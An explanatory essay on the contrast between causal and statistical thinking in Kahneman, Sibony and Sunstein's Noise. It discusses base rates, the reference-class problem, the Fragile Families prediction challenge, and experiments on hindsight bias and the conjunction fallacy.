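# Causal and statistical thinking in Noise: how the story of a single case hides what we do not know

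## Two ways to explain a case: by its story or by its class

In *Noise* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the strategy professor Olivier Sibony and the law professor Cass Sunstein ask why professionals so often disagree about the same case when they should reach the same judgment. Most of their examples come from courts, insurers, hospitals and hiring committees, but they also make a more general claim about explanation, most fully in chapter 12. People can make sense of an event by telling the story that led to it, which they call causal thinking, or by treating it as one of a class of similar cases and asking how such cases usually turn out, which they call statistical thinking. They argue that stories come so easily that people rarely consider the class, and that the world therefore looks more predictable than it is.

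### Bias, noise and the error equation

The book opens at a shooting range. Each of four teams has five friends who share a rifle and fire one shot each. Team A's shots cluster on the bull's-eye, and Team B's cluster off to one side. Team C's are widely scattered, roughly centered on the bull's-eye, and Team D's are widely scattered and off to one side. Team B has a bias, which is the average error of a set of judgments. Team C has noise, which is unwanted variability in judgments that should be identical.

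A cluster of shots off to one side suggests a cause, perhaps a bent gunsight, and helps us predict where the next shot will land. Kahneman and colleagues write of Team C's scattered shots that "no interesting hypothesis comes to mind". We can say only that its members are poor shots. Yet noise is in one respect easier to measure than bias. Someone who sees only the back of the target cannot tell whether Team A or Team B shot better, but can see that C and D are noisy. Similarly, an insurer can measure how far its underwriters disagree about the price of a risk even if it never learns the correct price.

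Chapter 5 gives the arithmetic. Write the error of each judgment as the bias plus a leftover. The leftovers average to zero, because the bias is already the average error. Now square every error and take the mean. The cross term is twice the bias times the average leftover, so it vanishes, and what remains is

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

where noise is the standard deviation of the judgments, a typical distance from their mean. The authors illustrate it with an invented retailer whose forecasters estimate its market share in one region. Their forecasts average 44% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the true share turns out to be 34%. Bias and noise are both 10, so the mean squared error is 100 + 100 = 200. Halving either of them brings it down to 125. This is hard to believe in the case of noise, since the forecasts then bunch more tightly around a wrong number, and 98%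 of them are too high where 84% were before. But the largest misses have gone, and squaring makes large misses expensive.

The equation covers predictions, where there is a true value to estimate. Kahneman and colleagues do not apply it to evaluations such as prison sentences. It is also unsuited to decisions in which an error in one direction is far worse than an equal error in the other, as when an engineer sets the maximum load of an elevator.

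### The eviction of the Joneses

Chapter 12 turns from measuring judgments to explaining events. The reader imagines being a social worker who follows many poor families and has just heard that one of them, the Joneses, has been evicted. Jessica Jones, the breadwinner, lost her job some months ago and could not find another. She paid part of the rent and pleaded with the building manager several times. The social worker spoke to him too, but he would not change his mind. After this account, the eviction seems sad and more or less inevitable.

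A statistician would start from families that resemble the Joneses in whatever respects help to predict eviction, and would ask what share of them lose their homes. The eviction then appears as a likely or an unlikely outcome for a family of that kind. If it was unlikely, it may still have happened, since unlikely things happen to some members of any large class. (Causal thinking in this sense is different from what statisticians call causal inference, which compares groups and so belongs on the statistical side of the contrast.)

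When people hear of the eviction, which they did not expect, they search their memory for something that could have caused it. There are nearly unlimited candidates, from the job market to the manager's temper, so they almost always find one. They stop at the first that makes a good story, and do not count the families who had the same troubles but kept their homes.

If the Joneses had stayed instead, we would have credited Jessica's tenacity and an understanding manager, and found that story just as satisfying. Kahneman and colleagues point out that the manager is unbending in one version and kind in the other, and that the only evidence of his character is what he did about the rent. We infer his character from the outcome and then use it to explain the outcome. Financial journalists do the same with share prices, using the same headlines to explain a fall (investors are worried) or a rise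 (investors remain confident).

The story can still be true. Losing a job surely makes eviction more likely, and it may well be why this family was evicted. But the story leaves out how much more likely, and because it fits either outcome, it doesn't help us predict whether a family will be evicted.

Chapter 12 overstates the link between explanation and prediction. The authors write that "causation does imply correlation", so that people who cannot predict an outcome have not understood its causes. *Thinking fast, slow, and not at all* (2021), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, calls the claim erroneous and credits Rachael Meager with spotting it. For example, a furnace controlled by a thermostat heats a house, but it burns the most fuel on the coldest days. In a well-regulated house, the indoor temperature therefore hardly varies with fuel use, and the correlation between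 them is close to zero. A weak correlation is thus poor proof that nobody has found the causes. It is still good evidence that nobody can yet forecast the outcome from the factors in question, which is all the argument about the Joneses requires.

### The valley of the normal

Few people notice that their stories would have fitted the opposite outcome, because most events give them no reason to check. Some events surprise people, such as a deadly pandemic or the discovery that a star hedge fund is a fraud. Others they actively expect, such as a second-grader's return from school at the usual hour. Kahneman and colleagues call the wide range in between the valley of the normal. A neighbour passing in the street may smile or only nod, and neither calls for an explanation, though no one could have predicted which it would be. The eviction belongs in this valley, as would the family's staying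 in their home. When an event in the valley occurs, its explanation seems obvious, and people then largely forget that they had been unsure, which is called hindsight bias.

Causal thinking takes little effort in daily life because people sort events into normal and abnormal as they happen and try to explain only the abnormal ones. If a neighbour's nod is unusually curt, they look for a reason. When the known facts don't offer one, they infer a new fact (the manager must be an exceptionally kind man). They are really surprised only when that fails too.

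Statistical thinking has no such shortcut, which is why *Noise* calls it effortful. It requires the slow, deliberate thought that Kahneman elsewhere calls System 2 and, beyond an elementary level, training. Someone has to decide which class the case belongs to, find the figures for that class, and give them enough weight against far more vivid facts. People tend to turn even a statistical finding back into a story. They say that a team failed because it lacked experience, although they could easily name inexperienced teams that succeeded, and the correlation between experience and success is at best moderate.

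### What the class adds: Gambardi and Julie

Kahneman and colleagues call a judgment that starts from how similar cases turned out the outside view, or the statistical view. The opposite is the inside view, which builds a judgment from the particulars of the case. Two worked examples show how much the answer can change when a forecaster starts with the class.

Chapter 4 introduces Michael Gambardi, an invented candidate for chief executive of a regional financial firm. He is thirty-seven and has a Harvard business degree. After two of his start-ups failed, he rose quickly at a large insurer and then steadied a financial company that was in danger of collapse. Colleagues vouch for his integrity but find him domineering and abrasive. The authors asked 115 MBA students how likely he was to keep the new job for two years, and their answers ranged from 10% to 95%.

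The description gave the students a good deal of information, but not how long chief executives generally last, which chapter 13 supplies. About 15% of chief executives in US companies leave their posts each year, so the chance of staying one year is 0.85 and the chance of staying two is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%. This estimate is rough because it assumes that new and long-serving executives are equally likely to leave, but it requires no facts about Gambardi. A forecaster who says 30% may still be right, but has to explain why Gambardi is so much more likely to leave than the usual chief executive. The authors admit that they wrote the case to illustrate noise and took weeks to notice that they had ignored the base rate themselves.

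Chapter 14 of Noise describes Julie, a university student about to graduate. Readers learn only that she read fluently at the age of four, and have to guess her grade point average on the American scale from 0 to 4. Most people familiar with the scale guess about 3.7 or 3.8. Julie was an unusually but not extraordinarily early reader, so they choose a matching grade, one that is unusually but not extraordinarily high. Noise reports that groups asked what percentage of her class read earlier than Julie give the same figures as groups asked what percentage has better grades. Giving the same figures would be correct only if early reading predicted grades perfectly, but a terrible accident, an inspiring teacher or her parents' bitter divorce could have affected her grades in the years between.

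Appendix C of the book gives the correction:

prediction = class average + r × (intuitive guess − class average)

Here r is the correlation between the evidence and the outcome, a measure from −1 to 1 of how closely two quantities go together. Matching puts Julie as many standard deviations above her classmates in grades as she was in reading. The formula puts her only r times as many above them. The best guess is therefore the average if the evidence is worthless (r = 0) and the intuitive guess if it is perfect (r = 1). With a class average of 3.2, an intuitive guess of 3.8 and a correlation of .20, the prediction is 3.2 + .20 × 0.6 = 3.32. The .20 is an assumption, and Kahneman and colleagues think it is probably an upper bound. Even a correlation of .40 would give 3.44, which is still nearer to the average than to the intuitive guess.

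*Noise* acknowledges that the method has a drawback, because corrected predictions never forecast outliers. Someone using the formula will not predict that a start-up worth $1 billion will one day be worth several hundred times as much, and when that happens the failure will be conspicuous. But the formula minimises squared error over many cases, and most companies that look exceptional today will look less so later.

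### Where the distinction comes from

The idea is more than forty years older than the book. In a 1979 paper on intuitive prediction, Kahneman and his long-time collaborator Amos Tversky distinguished singular information, or evidence about the particular case, from distributional information, or knowledge of how similar cases turned out. They thought that forecasters rely far too much on singular information, and they proposed a corrective procedure that is essentially the same as the one for Julie.

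The names "inside view" and "outside view" come from a 1993 paper by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo on why managers combine bold forecasts with timid choices. It describes a team, including Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum. The members expected to need between 18 and 30 months, but the work took eight years. After they gave their estimates, one of them, an expert on curricula, tried to recall comparable teams. He said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He had known this all along but had not thought of it when making his own estimate.

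By 2018 Kahneman was describing the contrast as more than a forecasting technique. Experientia's *Daniel Kahneman on cutting through the noise* quotes his answer when the economist Tyler Cowen asked him in a public interview about the main theme of his coming book. He said that noise was an underestimated problem and that there was "something deep about two ways of thinking", which he called "statistical versus causal". Noise belonged to the statistical way, he said, and bias was inherently causal. He also told Cowen, in a passage reprinted by the economics blog Conversable Economist, that noise and bias are independent sources of error, so reducing either improves accuracy. The papers of 1979 and 1993 had dealt with people about to make a prediction. *Noise* extends the distinction to people looking back, like the social worker, and treats the stories they tell as one reason for their overconfidence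 about the future.

### Which class?

A forecaster who takes the outside view predicts a case from its class, but every case belongs to many classes. Gambardi is a chief executive of a US company, and about 15% of those leave each year. He is also a newly appointed chief executive, an outsider to the firm, the head of a regional financial company and a manager whom interviewers called arrogant. Many chief executives leave by retiring, which he is unlikely to do at thirty-seven. Each of these classes has its own rate of turnover. If one loses 10% of its members a year and another loses 20%, his chance of lasting two years is 81% based on the first and 64% based on the second, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either.

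Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. According to Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, it arises whenever an event can be classified in several ways and its probability changes with the classification. Most philosophers had seen it as a difficulty, perhaps a fatal one, for frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency within some class. Hájek argues that versions of the main rival views have the same problem. One rival view is that a probability is a person's degree of belief. If any consistent set of beliefs is acceptable, we don't need to choose a class, but then it is hard to see why anyone should let such a number guide a decision. If beliefs must be based on observed frequencies, we again have to choose which frequencies to use. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) similarly concludes that the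 hard question is which objective considerations should constrain a belief about a single case, and that reinterpreting "probability" does not settle it.

The narrowest class that fits Gambardi has the fewest members, so its survival rate is the hardest to estimate. If the true rate is 72%, an estimate from a sample of 2,000 executives is typically off by about one percentage point, while an estimate from twenty abrasive outsiders in their thirties is typically off by ten. In the terms of the error equation, a broad class risks bias, because its members may differ from Gambardi in ways that matter, and a narrow class adds noise. Statisticians have tools for balancing the two. A University of Kent blog post describes E. K. Cheng's 2009 proposal that the law choose between classes using a standard criterion for comparing statistical models, one that rewards fit and penalises complexity. This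 makes the choice consistent from one case to the next, but it requires data on all the candidate classes, which a hiring committee seldom has.

Kahneman and colleagues reply more modestly that the 72% is "only a starting point" (chapter 13) and that the specifics of Gambardi's case will affect the final estimate. On this view, it matters less whether "abrasive" helps to define the class or counts as evidence about a member of it, as long as we count it only once and give it a sensible weight.

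How well the reply works depends on how informative the particulars are. The formula for Julie, applied loosely to a probability, illustrates this. Suppose two forecasters both have a hunch of 40% and give it a weight of .20. If one starts from 81% and the other from 64%, they end at about 73% and 59%, so their disagreement shrinks only from 17 points to 14. When evidence about the individual is weak, the choice of class largely decides the answer, and this is also when the outside view is most useful.

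Even so, the procedure removes much of the scatter. If the hunches range from 10% to 95%, as the students' did, and the starting points range from 64% to 81%, the same weight of .20 puts every corrected estimate between 53% and 84%. The forecasters will agree more closely, but if they all start from classes that fit Gambardi badly, they will share a bias that their agreement cannot reveal.

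## What prediction contests and track records show about the limits of prediction

Forecasters who agree can all be wrong, even if they share no bias. Suppose ten careful people predict that a marriage will last, but four years later one partner falls in love with a new colleague and the marriage ends. None of the ten judged badly, because the fact they needed did not exist when they made the prediction.

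Chapter 11 of *Noise* calls this objective ignorance and divides it into two kinds. Intractable uncertainty is what nobody could have known at the time, like the new colleague. Imperfect information is what somebody could have found out but the forecaster did not, like a reference that a hiring committee never asked for. More effort can reduce imperfect information but not intractable uncertainty.

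Bias and noise are faults of the people who judge, while objective ignorance comes from their situation and would affect a flawless judge with the same file just as much. This difference is lost when the error equation is applied to a single case. If everyone expects a new chief executive to stay and she dies in a car crash, all the forecasts miss in the same direction, so the miss counts as bias. Over many cases, such misses fall on both sides and no longer look like bias, but they keep the correlation between predictions and outcomes low.

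### How good is a correlation of .28?

Few people have a feel for whether a correlation of .28 is impressive. Kahneman and colleagues therefore translate correlations into percent concordant, or PC. Take two cases at random: PC is the chance that the one with the higher prediction also has the higher outcome. Tossing a coin gives 50% and perfect prediction gives 100%. For normally distributed quantities,

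PC = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The formula comes from geometry. Subtracting one case from the other leaves a difference in prediction and a difference in outcome, which also have correlation r. After rescaling, we can write the first difference as U and the second as rU + √(1 − r²)V, where U and V are independent standard normal variables. The point (U, V) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, and the two differences have the same sign in a fraction 1 − arccos(r)/π of those directions. This fraction equals the expression above. With r = .28, the arcsine is about .284, so PC is 59%.

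When Kahneman and colleagues asked executives how often the candidate they rate higher turns out to be the better performer, the executives usually guessed between 75% and 85%. The average in the research *Noise* cites is 59%. Being right 75% of the time requires a correlation of .71 between ratings and performance, and 85% requires .89. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for, so the executives were in effect claiming to account for 50% to 79% of the variation in performance, while the research average corresponds to about 8%.

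### Experts and formulas

Executives may simply be bad at hiring, in which case their record is weak evidence of objective ignorance. The best-known study of political forecasting is open to the same doubt. Over about two decades, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from nearly 300 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. He typically offered them three possible futures, such as more of something, less of it, or no change. The experts did barely better than if they had given each future a probability of one third, and they were much too confident.

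Kahneman and colleagues blame the experts only for believing they could succeed at an impossible task, not for their wrong forecasts. Tetlock's data alone cannot establish that the task was impossible, because the 300 people he studied could have forecast badly even if better forecasters existed elsewhere. He later found better forecasters, though mostly on questions that closed within about a year.

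Comparing people with formulas gives a slightly better idea of the limits of prediction. A review published in 2000 covered 136 comparisons of clinicians with mechanical rules, on subjects from medical diagnosis to fitness for military service. The rules were clearly more accurate in 63 comparisons and the clinicians in 8, with the rest roughly tied. The median hit rate was 68% for the clinicians and 73% for the rules. A rule always gives the same answer for the same case, so it has none of the noise that people have, but at the median the rules were still wrong more than a quarter of the time. Some of those errors must come from poor rules. A hit rate is also hard to interpret without the base rate, because if 70% of patients recover, always predicting recovery is right 70% of the time.

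### The Fragile Families Challenge

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports a contest that supplied the good data and good methods these forecasters may have lacked. The contest used a long-running study of thousands of children born in large US cities around the year 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers had interviewed the families at the birth and when the child was 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. By age 9 they were questioning the mother, the father, a teacher and the child. They had also visited the homes to give vocabulary and reading tests, weigh and measure the children, and observe the neighborhood. The data from birth to age 9 included 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families.

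Teams in the contest predicted six outcomes at age 15: the child's grade point average, the child's grit (perseverance), eviction, material hardship in the household, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training. The organisers gave every team the early data on all the families and the six outcomes for half of them, and the teams had to predict the outcomes for the other half. The organisers used some of those remaining outcomes to score entries on a public leaderboard and withheld the rest until the contest closed, so that nobody could tune a model to fit them. Between March and August 2017, 160 teams submitted valid entries, and many used machine learning. Their task was easier than real forecasting, because they could already see the age-15 outcomes for half the families.

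The score was

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of predicting the training average for everyone)

summed over the held-out families. Zero means no better than the average, and one means perfect. When predictions are well calibrated, the square root of R² is the correlation between predictions and outcomes, and this is how one gets from the contest's scores to the correlations in *Noise*. Salganik and Edin (2024), in *The unpredictability of life outcomes*, list the best score for each outcome. The other columns below follow from it, apart from rounding.

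| Outcome at age 15 | Best R² | r | PC | Typical error, compared with predicting the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material hardship | .23 | .48 | 66% | 12% smaller |
| School grades | .19 | .44 | 65% | 10% smaller |
| Grit | .06 | .24 | 58% | 3% smaller |
| Eviction | .05 | .22 | 57% | 3% smaller |
| Job training | .05 | .22 | 57% | 3% smaller |
| Layoff | .03 | .17 | 55% | 2% smaller |

The two outcomes at the top are aggregates. Grades combine four school subjects and hardship combines many separate troubles, so some of the luck averages out.

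The PC figures for the last three rows are rough, because the formula assumes bell-shaped quantities and a family is either evicted or not. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, a 2025 reanalysis, also warns against comparing R² across outcomes that differ in how common they are. In the training data, 6% of families had been evicted, while 21% of caregivers had lost a job. If we pair each family that lost its home with one that kept it, a model of a rare outcome can give the evicted family the higher risk in 70% or more of the pairs and still have an R² of only .05. If the winning model was well calibrated, it gave the families who were later evicted an average risk of about 11% and everyone else about 6%, a difference too small to be of much use to a caseworker.

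The thousands of variables didn't help much either. Salganik and colleagues compared the entries with a simple regression on four variables that an expert had picked. Three described the mother at the child's birth (her race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured at age 9. The regression did only slightly worse than the best entries and better than many others.

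The teams made similar errors, so the errors do not look like noise. For every outcome, the two most divergent entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. All the teams predicted some children well, and all of them missed others badly, usually the ones with unusually high or low grades. Averaging the entries, which is the standard way to reduce noise, did not substantially improve the predictions. The similar errors may come from ignorance that no method could overcome, or from the limits of the one dataset the teams used.

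### Does poor prediction mean poor understanding?

By 2020 researchers had published more than 750 articles using data from this study, and most readers would have said that the articles taught us something about how children grow up. Salganik and colleagues see three ways to reconcile this with the results. Our understanding may be poor. Understanding may consist of something other than prediction, such as accurate description or knowledge of what causes what. Or our beliefs may be correct but incomplete, lacking a theory of why lives are so hard to predict.

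*Noise* takes the first view because it holds that causation implies correlation. That is not always true, as Rachael Meager objected and the thermostat example illustrated.

A correlation can also disappear because two effects cancel. Suppose a city gives emergency money to families who are behind on the rent. Being behind raises the risk of eviction by ten percentage points, and the money lowers it by ten. Families with and without the money are then evicted at the same rate, so the correlation between aid and eviction is zero. But if the city stopped the aid, the eviction rate among the aided families would rise by ten points. A reader commenting on *Thinking fast, slow, and not at all* writes this as y = z − x plus other influences, where x always equals z.

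Other readers defended the book by saying that exact cancellation almost never occurs by chance. Andrew Gelman, the statistician who wrote the post, replied that this makes the claim defensible but nearly uninformative. A correlation that is not exactly zero may still have the wrong sign. In the example, if the money lowered the risk by eight points instead of ten, aided families would be evicted more often than the others and the aid would look harmful.

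Kahneman replied in the comments that he had written the sentence himself and that it should be read in the context of this contest. He meant that if the best model explains so little about evictions, the variables cannot have included the main causes. He also offered a new wording, that causation implies prediction. Gelman did not accept this either. He argued that knowing a cause lets us predict the result of an experiment, which is different from predicting who in an existing population will be evicted. He added that R² depends on who is in the sample. It is easy to predict that a professor with a steady salary and a modest rent will keep his home, but a study of fragile families leaves out most of the easy cases.

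I think Gelman has the stronger argument in this exchange, but much of the book's argument still holds. In an invented example, a tutoring programme raises grades by 0.2 points, where grades have a standard deviation of 0.7. Researchers assign 2,000 children to it at random and compare them with 2,000 others. The standard error of the difference is about 0.02, so the effect is clearly distinguishable from zero. Yet tutoring accounts for only 2% of the variation in grades, and a random tutored child does better than a random untutored one just 58% of the time. We would know that the programme works and still know almost nothing about how any particular child will do. Low accuracy therefore limits what anyone can claim about individual cases, such as the social worker's account of the Joneses, but it doesn't undermine findings about averages.

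### A limit of the world or a limit of the data?

*Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) defines predictability as the highest accuracy that any method could reach, whether or not current methods reach it. A contest gives only a lower bound on that limit. One team scored .19 on school grades, so the limit for those data is at least about .19 and could be much higher.

To find out what the models had missed, some of the organisers went back to the families. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, start from a standard decomposition:

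expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Children with identical answers to all 12,942 questions would still have different grades at 15. Irreducible error is the variance in grades within such groups, averaged across the groups, and no method can remove it without new information. Learning error is the average squared gap between a model's prediction and the true mean of the group. Irreducible error is thus objective ignorance relative to a particular dataset, while a forecaster's bias and noise are both part of learning error.

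The researchers interviewed 73 people in 40 families, choosing many children whose grades were far above or below the best model's prediction. To avoid leading questions, the main interviewer was not told the children's predicted or actual grades. Bella was predicted to average 3.06 but averaged 1.50. Her father had died and her mother had become depressed after the last data available to the models were collected. Charles, who attended an online school, was predicted to average 3.15 but averaged 1.75. He had spent that one term studying in the basement, where he often played video games, and his grades recovered once his mother ordered him back upstairs.

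In other cases the information existed at age 9, but the survey did not collect it. Lola's average was 3.75, higher than the predicted 3.04. An elderly neighbor had got her ready for school each morning while her mother was involved in illegal activities. Hennessey had answered on the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options. That answer could not show that the two fought physically and that her mother sometimes threw her out. Hennessey's average was 1.25, where the model predicted 2.71.

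These persuasive accounts are the kind of causal story that *Noise* warns about. The families already knew how things had turned out when they told these stories. Nobody counted the children who lost a father and kept up their grades, or who played games in a basement and did fine. Lundberg and colleagues say only that such events "may have caused" the surprises. The interviews are good evidence that the data left out things that could matter, but they cannot show how much of the error each kind of omission explains, or how much better a model would do with the missing facts. They also did not produce a short list of extra questions that would have improved the predictions for most children.

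Learning error may be large too. With data on only 2,121 families, a model is unlikely to estimate accurately how thousands of variables combine. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and allowed only pairs of them to interact, the model would have 500,500 coefficients to estimate. Collecting more families would reduce the learning error but not the irreducible error. Asking more questions would reduce the irreducible error but might raise the learning error, because the model would have more to learn from the same number of cases.

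Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that the contest would reveal a real limit only if two conditions held. The models must be varied enough, and the data plentiful enough, for the best entry to come close to the best possible one. The poor results must also be due to the outcome itself and not to missing or badly measured variables. They find that the models were varied but the sample was small for so many variables, and the interviews are evidence against the second condition. They also note that these families were poorer than average and that adolescence is a volatile age. They conclude that predictions of individual lives from the data typically available will probably be poor, especially for young and marginalised people, but they reject the stronger claim that lives are inherently unpredictable.

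Results from other settings support this caution. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a 2025 study of Americans in their forties that predicted hourly wages with an R² of .53, compared with .23 for the best score in the contest, but predicted total income and employment poorly. By the formula above, .53 corresponds to a correlation of .73 and a PC of about 76%, roughly what the executives claimed for their hiring. Wages in mid-life are fairly stable, so past wages probably predict future ones well. Other researchers have predicted with high accuracy which students will drop out. A model trained on the labor and health records of the Danish population predicted deaths with an accuracy of about 78%, but that figure is a hit rate, so we cannot compare it with an R².

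Language models may help with both kinds of error. A child's own words can include details that a four-option question leaves out, and a model already trained on a great deal of text does not have to learn everything from 2,121 families. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) tests this on essays by people born in Britain in 1958, and reports predictions close to or better than those from genetic data or expert assessment. It is unclear whether this would carry over to children today, or to events like eviction. The paper also acknowledges that successful prediction does not explain which features of the essays are connected with the outcomes, or why.

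## What experiments show about stories, hindsight and unseen disagreement

The families whom Lundberg and colleagues interviewed already knew the children's grades when they explained them, and an interviewer can't remove that knowledge. Experimenters can measure the effect of knowing an outcome by telling it to some people, withholding it from others, and comparing how likely each group thinks it was.

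### Knowing how it turned out

Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003) reports the classic experiments on hindsight. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read nothing more. Four other groups each read an extra sentence that presented a different outcome as the true one, so three of the four were misinformed. Everyone then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the passage.

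| Outcome | Estimate by students told no outcome | Estimate by students told that this one happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff ran the same test with other students and other events, including a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, students who had read that an outcome happened gave it a higher probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The outcome also changed how they read the passage, much as it changes how readers see the building manager in the Joneses' story. Asked how important it was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses, students who believed the British had won rated it 5.78 on a scale from one to seven, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won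 rated it 4.11.

Raising an estimate after learning the outcome can be reasonable, because the outcome is evidence about what such wars are like. Someone who had tallied six similar wars and then added a seventh would raise the estimate for its outcome by about 11 points on average, almost exactly as much as the students did. But people err when they try to set the outcome aside. In a second experiment, 80 students who had read an outcome tried to answer as they would have without knowing it, and their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. In a third, students guessed what other, uninformed students had answered. Those who knew an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not.

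Hindsight also distorts people's memory of their own forecasts. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances that various events would happen on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. When asked to recall their estimates up to six months later, the same people remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the events they believed had happened.

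Later researchers have usually found hindsight bias but disagree about its size. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and got a correlation of only .17. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online register of replications, reports that Chen and colleagues successfully repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 people and found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 Brazilians but found no reliable difference, and pooling all their comparisons gave only 0.12 standard deviations. If the estimates roughly follow a bell curve, a random person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than a random person who doesn't about 66% of the time in Chen's study and 53% in Seda's.

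Some people can also correct for what they know. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports an experiment in which participants put the actual outcome at 59% in hindsight, but at 49% when then asked to judge as if in foresight. That drop is as large as the usual hindsight effect. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants misremembered their expectations as closer to what happened, yet rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable than they had beforehand. Together, these findings support a common, moderate distortion. Chapter 12 of *Noise* seems to need a stronger one for its account that people largely forget they were ever unsure about events in the valley of the normal.

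### Adding a cause

A story can also make a future event seem more likely. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that both the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The second probability cannot be higher, because relations are suspended whenever both events happen. Yet the geometric mean estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

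Students at the University of British Columbia did the same with disasters. They gave a probability of 2.2% to a flood somewhere in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% to a California earthquake that causes such a flood. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

The arithmetic suggests where the error comes from:

P(invasion and suspension) = P(invasion) × P(suspension, given an invasion)

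Suppose a forecaster thinks an invasion has a 1% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 40% chance of leading to a suspension. The forecaster should then put the chance of both at 0.4%. But the 40% comes to mind more easily because it measures how coherent the story is, and Tversky and Kahneman think it raises the estimate.

No forecaster in Istanbul was inconsistent, since each saw only one version. The first group may also have been further from the truth. Someone who had not thought of Poland might put the chance of a suspension too low, and the scenario would show them a way it could happen. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can usefully stimulate the imagination in this way. They object to using them as the main way to judge probability, because each added event makes a scenario less likely but can make it more convincing.

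Stories that people imagine for themselves can also make an outcome seem more likely. Before the US presidential election of 1976, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who had imagined a Carter victory then thought it more likely than those who had imagined a Ford victory. *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviewed studies of this type and proposed a mechanism. To explain a possibility, people temporarily assume that it is true and ask how well it accounts for the evidence. While they do so, they frame the problem around that possibility, interpret the evidence in its favour and stop looking for alternatives. Some of the resulting confidence remains afterwards. If Koehler is right, hindsight may work similarly, except that people already know the outcome is true.

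The mechanism also suggests a remedy, which is to explain a second outcome. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found that people who explained two plausible outcomes instead of one no longer showed the inflated confidence, even when the second outcome was not the opposite of the first. The social worker in chapter 12 could try explaining why the Joneses might have kept their home.

### Statistics that fit into a story

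If stories displace statistics in people's thinking, people should ignore base rates even when they are told them. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known test of this, a cab hits someone at night and drives off. In the city, 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness, who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time, says the cab was Blue. In 100 such accidents, we would expect the witness to call 12 of the 15 Blue cabs Blue, and to mistakenly call 17 of the 85 Green cabs Blue. So when the witness says Blue, the cab is Blue in 12 cases out of 29, or 41%. But according to Hofstra University's *Base-Rate Fallacy*, people tend to put the probability at about 80%, which is the witness's reliability.

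Tversky and Kahneman then changed one sentence. The two companies were now the same size, but Green cabs were involved in 85% of the accidents. The calculation is unchanged, yet the median answer fell to 60%. The new figure suggests that Green drivers are reckless, and a reckless driver belongs in a story about an accident. The original figure only describes the size of a fleet. (In fairness to the people who ignored it, a company's share of the cabs equals its share of the accidents only if both companies drive equally safely.)

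Icek Ajzen found the same pattern in 1977 with judgments about whether a particular student had passed an exam. People gave the same pass rate much more weight when it indicated how hard the exam was than when it only reflected how a researcher had picked the sample. It is less certain how far this generalises. Steven Sloman later failed to reproduce the contrast with one of Tversky and Kahneman's own problems, and Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank describe causal relevance as one of several conjectures about when people use base rates, all resting on effects that are often weak.

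In 2007 Tevye Krynski and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that people reason about probabilities by building a model of what causes what and then fitting the numbers into it. On this view, people overlook a number when the model has no place for it. The usual test asks how likely a woman is to have breast cancer after a positive mammogram. In one version from this line of research, 80% of women with cancer test positive, and so do 15% of women without it. In the causal version, 30% of women have a benign cyst, and half of those test positive. Both versions give nearly the same rate of false positives, and if one woman in 100 has cancer, the answer to both is about 5%. But more people reason correctly in the causal version, because the cyst explains how a woman without cancer can test positive.

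Other researchers have reduced errors without adding a cause, by replacing percentages with counts. In a famous medical problem, a disease affects one person in 1,000 and a test gives a false positive for 5% of healthy people. Many doctors have said that a patient who tests positive is 95% likely to be ill. But among 1,000 people, one is ill and about 50 healthy people also test positive, so the answer is about 2%. When evolutionary psychologists wrote the problem with counts, 76% of their subjects solved it, and 92% did in the most favourable condition. Tversky and Kahneman had earlier found a similar effect with conjunctions. When they asked what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one, 65% of respondents gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many men in a sample of 100 fell into each group, only 25%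 did.

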